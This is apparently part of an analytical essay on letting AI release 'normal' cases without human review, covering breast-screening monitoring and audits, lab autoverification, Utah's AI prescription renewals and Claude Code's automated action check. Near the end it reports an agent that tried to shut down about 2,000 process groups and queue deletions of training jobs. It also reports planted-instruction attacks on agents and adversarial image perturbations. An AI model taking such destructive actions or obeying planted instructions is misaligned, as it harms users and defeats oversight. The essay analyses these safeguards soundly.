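Auditors will fall well short of finding every cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an American hospital over nine months. About 1% of the cases radiologists saw in that time showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.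 All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. But the result matches many experiments in which people overlook rare targets. In an audit of released cases, only one in 1,000 or 2,000 would show cancer, so auditors might miss more than 30% of the cancers. If they find only half, the programme has to re-read 36,000 cases instead of 18,000.

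Hiding the audited cases among ordinary ones would help, since auditors would not know that the AI had already cleared them. Evans and colleagues also suggest inserting known cancers as a routine quality check. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. If auditors found only 60% of the inserted cancers, the programme would know roughly how far its count of misses fell short, provided the inserted cancers were as subtle as those the AI clears.

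A programme can save some work by re-reading mainly cases that scored just below the release threshold. Suppose the higher-scoring half of released cases contains 80% of the missed cancers. An audit of that half alone would need 11,250 readings to expect to find the same nine or 18 cancers. But it would overlook cancers in cases that the software scores as clearly normal, which changing the threshold is also unlikely to catch. Some of the sample should therefore come from the lowest-scoring cases.

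### How ATMON works

Vara's certificate for release rests partly on a monitoring system called ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring. The company's press release, issued through Business Wire, and Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* describe what it does:

1. It sets an operating point for each site, which for a release system means the release threshold.
2. It checks every prediction against how the site is performing. It also tracks changes in mammography hardware, faults in the system and daily performance signals.
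3. It follows the site's cancer detection and recall rates.
4. It adjusts thresholds, and if the signals move outside set limits, it returns the site to full radiologist reading.
5. Vara reports its findings and decisions to the site in review sessions.

The design is well suited to catching failures like those in Scotland and London. A system that tracks machine changes and compares scores every day should detect a large shift within days, and stopping release automatically is safer than waiting for a committee to meet.

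A slow rise in missed cancers would be harder to notice. Vara says that ATMON builds on seven years of monitoring and 7.2 million reads, but it gained nearly all of that experience while people were reading the cases. Vara's *The Difference is in the Data* describes quarterly meetings at which the company and each radiologist review how often the radiologist overruled the AI and compare the results with biopsies. When the AI releases a case alone, no radiologist is there to overrule it, and few of these patients have a biopsy until symptoms appear. Vara's link to the cancer registry can supply the missing diagnoses, but only after doctors have made them. Vara's public descriptions do not mention re-reading a random sample of released cases.

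They also don't report which limits trigger a return to full reading, how often that has happened, how long ATMON takes to detect a known fault, or how often it raises a false alarm. These figures matter because the limits involve a trade-off. If each of 100 healthy sites had a 5% chance of crossing a limit in any month, an average of five sites a month would go back to full reading unnecessarily. Wider limits would reduce these false alarms but delay the response to a real fault.

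Vara could test much of this on its own archive. It could hide the radiologists' findings for the examinations the AI would have released, introduce an artificial fault, and measure how many cancers the system would have released before ATMON reacted. An independent group should do the analysis, because at present the company that sells the AI also decides whether it is working.

A radiologist never sees a released case and so depends entirely on the alarm. Vara compares the arrangement to an autopilot that alerts the pilots when they should take back control, but pilots stay in the cockpit with their own instruments.

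### Going back to full reading

The software can return a site to full reading at once, but radiologists still have to do the readings. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year, releases 60% of the cases and has one radiologist read each of the rest, which is the minimum Vara's certificate allows. It needs 40,000 readings a year. Having one radiologist read every case would take 100,000 readings, and returning to double reading would take 200,000, five times the usual number.

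If the programme employed only enough radiologists for 40,000 readings, and full single reading lasted two months, about 10,000 women would be waiting for results at the end. The programme would also have to re-read the cases of women it had already released. If a fault had gone unnoticed for six months, there would be 30,000 of these cases, and the radiologists would have no spare time to read them.

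Replacing only the second reader leaves a programme with much more human reading capacity to fall back on. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, this cut human readings from 249,916 to 133,943, so returning to two human readers would less than double the work. The lower figure includes readings by a second person for cases the AI could not process.

A programme can base its maximum release rate on the readers it could call on during a fault. If they could do k times their normal work for as long as a fault is likely to last, and one person reads each deferred case, the release rate should not exceed 1 − 1/k. If readers could manage 25% more work, the limit would be 20%. At a release rate of 60%, they would have to do 2.5 times their normal work, which few could keep up for long, so the programme would have to keep radiologists who normally do other work or arrange for help from elsewhere.

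Borrowing radiologists from other sites works for a local fault, but not when a manufacturer's upgrade affects every site in the same month. Programmes that rely on each other should therefore stagger their upgrades.

### Readers left with the harder cases

Release also changes the work of the people who read the deferred cases. Neither the PRAIM simulation nor the one in RSNA's summary of a rule-out system includes this change.

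In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and compared their decisions with those from the original screening.

| | Original screening | Half with cancer, no AI | Half with cancer, AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |

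The radiologists reading the enriched list found more cancers but would have recalled a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and became quicker to suspect it. They warn that AI triage could have the same effect. But the study radiologists were not the original readers and had no earlier images or patient histories, which probably explains some of the false alarms.

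Releasing cases raises prevalence far less. If 0.8% of all women have cancer and the system releases 60% of the healthy ones, about 2% of the deferred women have cancer. Evans and colleagues considered a rise from 0.3% to 1% too small to change how radiologists read, so release probably has only a modest effect. *Triage with AI* predicts that radiologists would find 30% more cancers among deferred cases, but neither study gives this much support. The higher recall rate in the AITIC trial may partly reflect a change in how radiologists read, but the software's advice could also explain it.

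Harder work may also tire readers. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* describes the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting targets the longer they look. Researchers first observed it during the Second World War in radar operators, whose detection declined within half an hour. The decline is steeper when targets are faint and the task makes heavy demands on memory. A list without easy cases is shorter but offers fewer moments of rest, so readers may need shorter sessions.

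Evidence on loss of skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which doctors who had been using AI routinely then worked without it. They found a precancerous polyp in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. The study made a single before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or working conditions could account for some of the fall.

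A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
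| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before. A moderate loss is still possible because the groups were small and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

In both studies the doctors still examined every bowel themselves. Release removes that practice for the cases it covers, so a radiologist might go years without seeing the clearest normal mammograms. This is a greater change than having a computer mark polyps, and the colonoscopy results cannot show what its effect would be. Trainees may never acquire the skill, as Nash and colleagues fear for chest X-rays.

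A random audit would put some normal images back into the workload, as Nash and colleagues suggest, and keep experienced readers in practice for a return to full reading. But trainees should read audited cases alongside a specialist, because on their own they will miss more of the cancers the audit is meant to find.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI in medical devices such as Vara's as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. For this kind of system, the article does not require a person to approve each result, so it does not rule out release.

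The Next Web reports that the EU has deferred these duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. It also notes that Vara's announcements disagree about whether the duties already apply: one says that the Act "will require" human oversight, and the chief executive's post says that it already does. The first is right. The duties do not yet apply, so no authority has had to decide whether ATMON is enough. ATMON clearly provides a way to stop the system. It is less clear whether people can be said to oversee results that none of them sees, though a random audit would make that easier to argue.

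Device law also affects corrections, because, as Roschewitz and colleagues point out, changing a certified product's behaviour after sale needs a procedure agreed with regulators in advance. A manufacturer that wants to reset thresholds whenever scores drift must therefore decide beforehand how far it may move them and who checks the result.

In Britain, the rules differ between services. Kelly and colleagues report that the NHS Breast Screening Programme requires two human readers, so it would have to change its guidelines to adopt release. It would also have to change its computer system, which could not automatically record an AI's result at the time of their study. Eight of the nine services they interviewed still tracked each woman's case on paper. Radiation rules require a person to sign off chest X-ray reports, but the NHS already lets DERM discharge patients with skin lesions.

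The US FDA has accepted autonomous diagnosis since it authorised IDx-DR in 2018. But the trade site RT Medical reports that when Vara received its European certificate, no regulator, including the FDA, had authorised release in breast imaging.

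## Does the argument hold outside screening?

Laboratories already send out blood results that nobody has checked. Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions, and some programming tools run an AI agent's routine commands without asking the user. All three release the easy cases and defer the rest, but screening has five features that make its safety argument easier:

- **A defined population.** A programme invites people by age and sex, so it can estimate how common the disease is among them.
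- **Separate cases.** Missing one woman's cancer does not change the next woman's mammogram.
- **A fixed question.** The software looks for the same disease in every image.
- **Limited harm per error.** A missed cancer can kill, but it harms one patient, and the next screening round offers another chance to find it.
- **Unaltered inputs.** Nobody is trying to make a cancer look normal.

### Blood results released by rule

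Laboratories call the practice autoverification. Software compares each result with written rules, sends it out if it passes them all, and otherwise holds it for a specialist. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* describes such rules for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months. The software released a result only if:

- the analyser had raised no warning
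- the value fell within set limits
- it had changed by no more than 8.5% since the patient's last test
- it passed a set of logic checks, which held back more results than the other three rules together.

People choose these limits, and two reasonable limits can lead to different decisions about the same result. A rise in HbA1c from 8.0% to 8.6% is a relative change of 7.5%, so it passes the third rule, but a rule that allowed an absolute change of only 0.5 percentage points would hold it for review. In the laboratory's test data, the two rules differed in this way on results from 1,618 patients.

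The software released 79% to 84% of HbA1c results, depending on the set-up. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports a release rate of 75.2% for 57,488 specimens. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, the rate was 71.1% for single tests but 21% for whole tubes, probably because a single held result holds up the whole tube. If each test had an independent 71.1% chance of passing, all five tests on a tube would pass 18% of the time.

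There is less evidence on errors. During a trial run of the thyroid system, two senior technologists checked a random 151 of the 4,540 results that had passed and found none that the rules should have held. By the rule of three, up to 2% could still have been wrong. At that rate, the 43,224 specimens that passed in the next three months would have included about 860 errors. The true number is probably far lower, but the audit was too small to show that. In those three months the laboratory also reviewed a sample of held results, but this could reveal only unnecessary holds, not results that were wrongly released.

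Even so, laboratories have two protections that screening lacks. Specialists can test written rules one at a time, as the Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* require before any result goes out automatically. The case also stays open after a result is released, because the doctor who ordered the test still reads it and knows the patient.

The rules also have an easier task, which is to check whether a measurement is believable rather than whether the patient is healthy. Their long use is therefore weak evidence for software that has to judge health. The cases are also not fully separate, since a badly calibrated analyser can shift every result it produces. Laboratories guard against this by regularly running samples of known concentration, much as a screening programme can insert known cancer cases.

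### Prescription renewal in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. Patients prove their identity and photograph their medicine or its label, and the software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the request to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a treatment.

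*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible. Most are common treatments for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list left out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included blood thinners, steroids and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

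In the same memorandum, the Office proposed removing flecainide. For blood thinners, it proposed that the software ask about bleeding before every refill and that renewals require up-to-date laboratory results. The laboratory requirement seems to conflict with the claim that no drug on the list needs laboratory monitoring.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors review |
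|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, which would be much weaker. Even the full review would prove little about any single drug, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. If the first two phases produced no serious errors among their 1,250 patients, the true serious error rate could still be as high as one in 420.

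TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor then looked at those cases, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations. As in the Finnish chest X-ray study, the second review could only raise the figure, because it covered only cases where the first doctor hadn't agreed. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

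The reference standard is a bigger problem, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys had begun to fail and no test result was available, the software and the doctor could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that a full medical record may show laboratory trends, new diagnoses and hospital notes that a pharmacy database lacks. It also accepts that such information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the ones the trial covers.

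The software deferred the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors thought 31% of these deferrals were overcautious. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would amount to raising the release threshold, so the 91% figure would no longer describe the system in use.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial. They argued that every refill needs a fresh look at doses, side effects and interactions. The Board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The state declined to suspend the trial because doctors were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That reason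 is a good defence of phase 1, but it does not justify phase 3. The American College of Physicians opposes any move to autonomous renewal without independently validated evidence.

The state makes a better argument from current practice. Busy clinics often approve refills with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Deferral also does more harm here than in screening, because a patient who waits for a doctor may run out of medicine. Under Chow's rule, greater harm from deferral justifies a higher release threshold. But how much higher depends on how often renewal does harm, which the trial has not yet measured.

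Prescription renewal lacks most of the features that help screening. Patients choose whether to use the service, so the Office cannot say how they differ from others. The software covers nearly 200 drugs and has to judge whether a patient's drug still suits them, and the danger of an error ranges from trivial to fatal. Patients also supply much of the evidence, and they want their prescriptions renewed.

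Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in phase 1, so its results describe assistance, not release. Perrone reports that by July the state had removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello calls most of the drugs low risk but warns that approving one use of AI quickly leads to others. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that by October Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI.

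### Agents that approve their routine actions automatically

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. Traditionally, the user approves the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an alternative that became the default for many users of the company's programming agent in August. An automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. Many blocked actions never reach a person because the agent often finds a safer route by itself. After repeated blocks, the tool returns to manual approval.

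Anthropic has published miss rates from several tests. An early version of the check missed about one in six of 52 real actions that overstepped an agent's instructions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Employees had blocked those actions or someone had flagged them later, so the test left out any that nobody noticed. A later version missed about one in nine dangerous commands planted in a study, and about one in 14 in a set of artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses. Anthropic warns against taking the one-in-14 figure as the miss rate in real use.

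Human approval did far worse in the study with planted commands. Of 1,053 paid testers, only 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, and testers became less careful the more prompts they had seen. The automated check missed 116 of the commands, but testers had caught only six of those, and those six are the misses that matter for a decision about release. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences. Anthropic, which sells the tool, arranged the study.

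The result raises a problem for the fallback, in which the tool can go back to asking the user if the check fails. Users approve 97% of such requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, but this will help only if they read the changes more carefully than the testers did.

### Why long chains multiply small risks

Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance that one action goes well is 0.999, and the chance that 1,000 in a row go well is

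0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The chance of at least one failure is therefore 63%. The chance is the same for 1,000 released mammograms with a 0.1% miss rate, but each miss harms one woman and doesn't affect the other results. An agent's actions are all part of one task, and a single failure can ruin that task or damage something outside it.

To keep the risk for a 1,000-action task to 1%, the risk per action would have to be about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300,000 actions without a failure.

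The risk per action depends on both the miss rate and how often the agent attempts something dangerous, which is the equivalent of prevalence in screening. Anthropic's published tests do not establish how often that happens. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a check that missed 11% of them would have a 10% chance of missing at least one dangerous action in 1,000 actions, compared with 58% for users who missed 86%.

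Real failures are not independent. An agent that has misunderstood its task may make the same mistake repeatedly, so failures may affect fewer tasks but do more damage in each. The harm is also hard to limit. In one long session at Anthropic, the check stopped an agent that had tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

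One advantage of agents over screening is that many of their failures become apparent quickly. A team will usually notice a deleted database within hours, but a leak of confidential data may stay hidden much longer.

### Inputs altered to look normal

An NPV measured only on ordinary inputs gives no information about inputs that somebody has altered to look normal. Suppose a system's NPV is 99.9% on ordinary inputs, but 1% of the cases it releases are dangerous ones that somebody has disguised. Its true NPV is then about 98.9%, and more testing on ordinary inputs would not reveal the difference.

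A larger test on ordinary cases does not rule out failures on deliberately altered inputs, because the person altering them is looking for the system's mistakes. That person may find an error too rare to appear in a million ordinary cases and use it repeatedly. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are only a partial safeguard, because an altered input may look familiar.

By 2019, Finlayson and colleagues had shown that changes too small for a person to see could reverse the output of image classifiers for skin cancer, collapsed lung and diabetic eye disease. Those classifiers are now old, and hardly anyone has a reason to hide a cancer from a screening programme. People have a stronger motive to fool a classifier when a cleared case gets them money, drugs or access to a computer.

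The current evidence comes mainly from agents, which read web pages and files that strangers may have written. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could make an agent act against its user. With the automated check on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models at the time, while 5.8% succeeded against a competitor's agent with a similar check. But the 720 attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios. If only the scenarios count as independent, the upper limit on the success rate is about 4%, not 0.4%. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, and an attacker who studied the newer models might do better.

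Utah's trial has had an adversarial test too. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about three months after the launch, reports no serious safety incidents, but it also reports that outside testers found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". The Office considers harm to typical users unlikely, but that assessment does not cover people who set out to deceive the software. Excluding controlled drugs is a better protection against them, because it removes much of their reason to deceive it.
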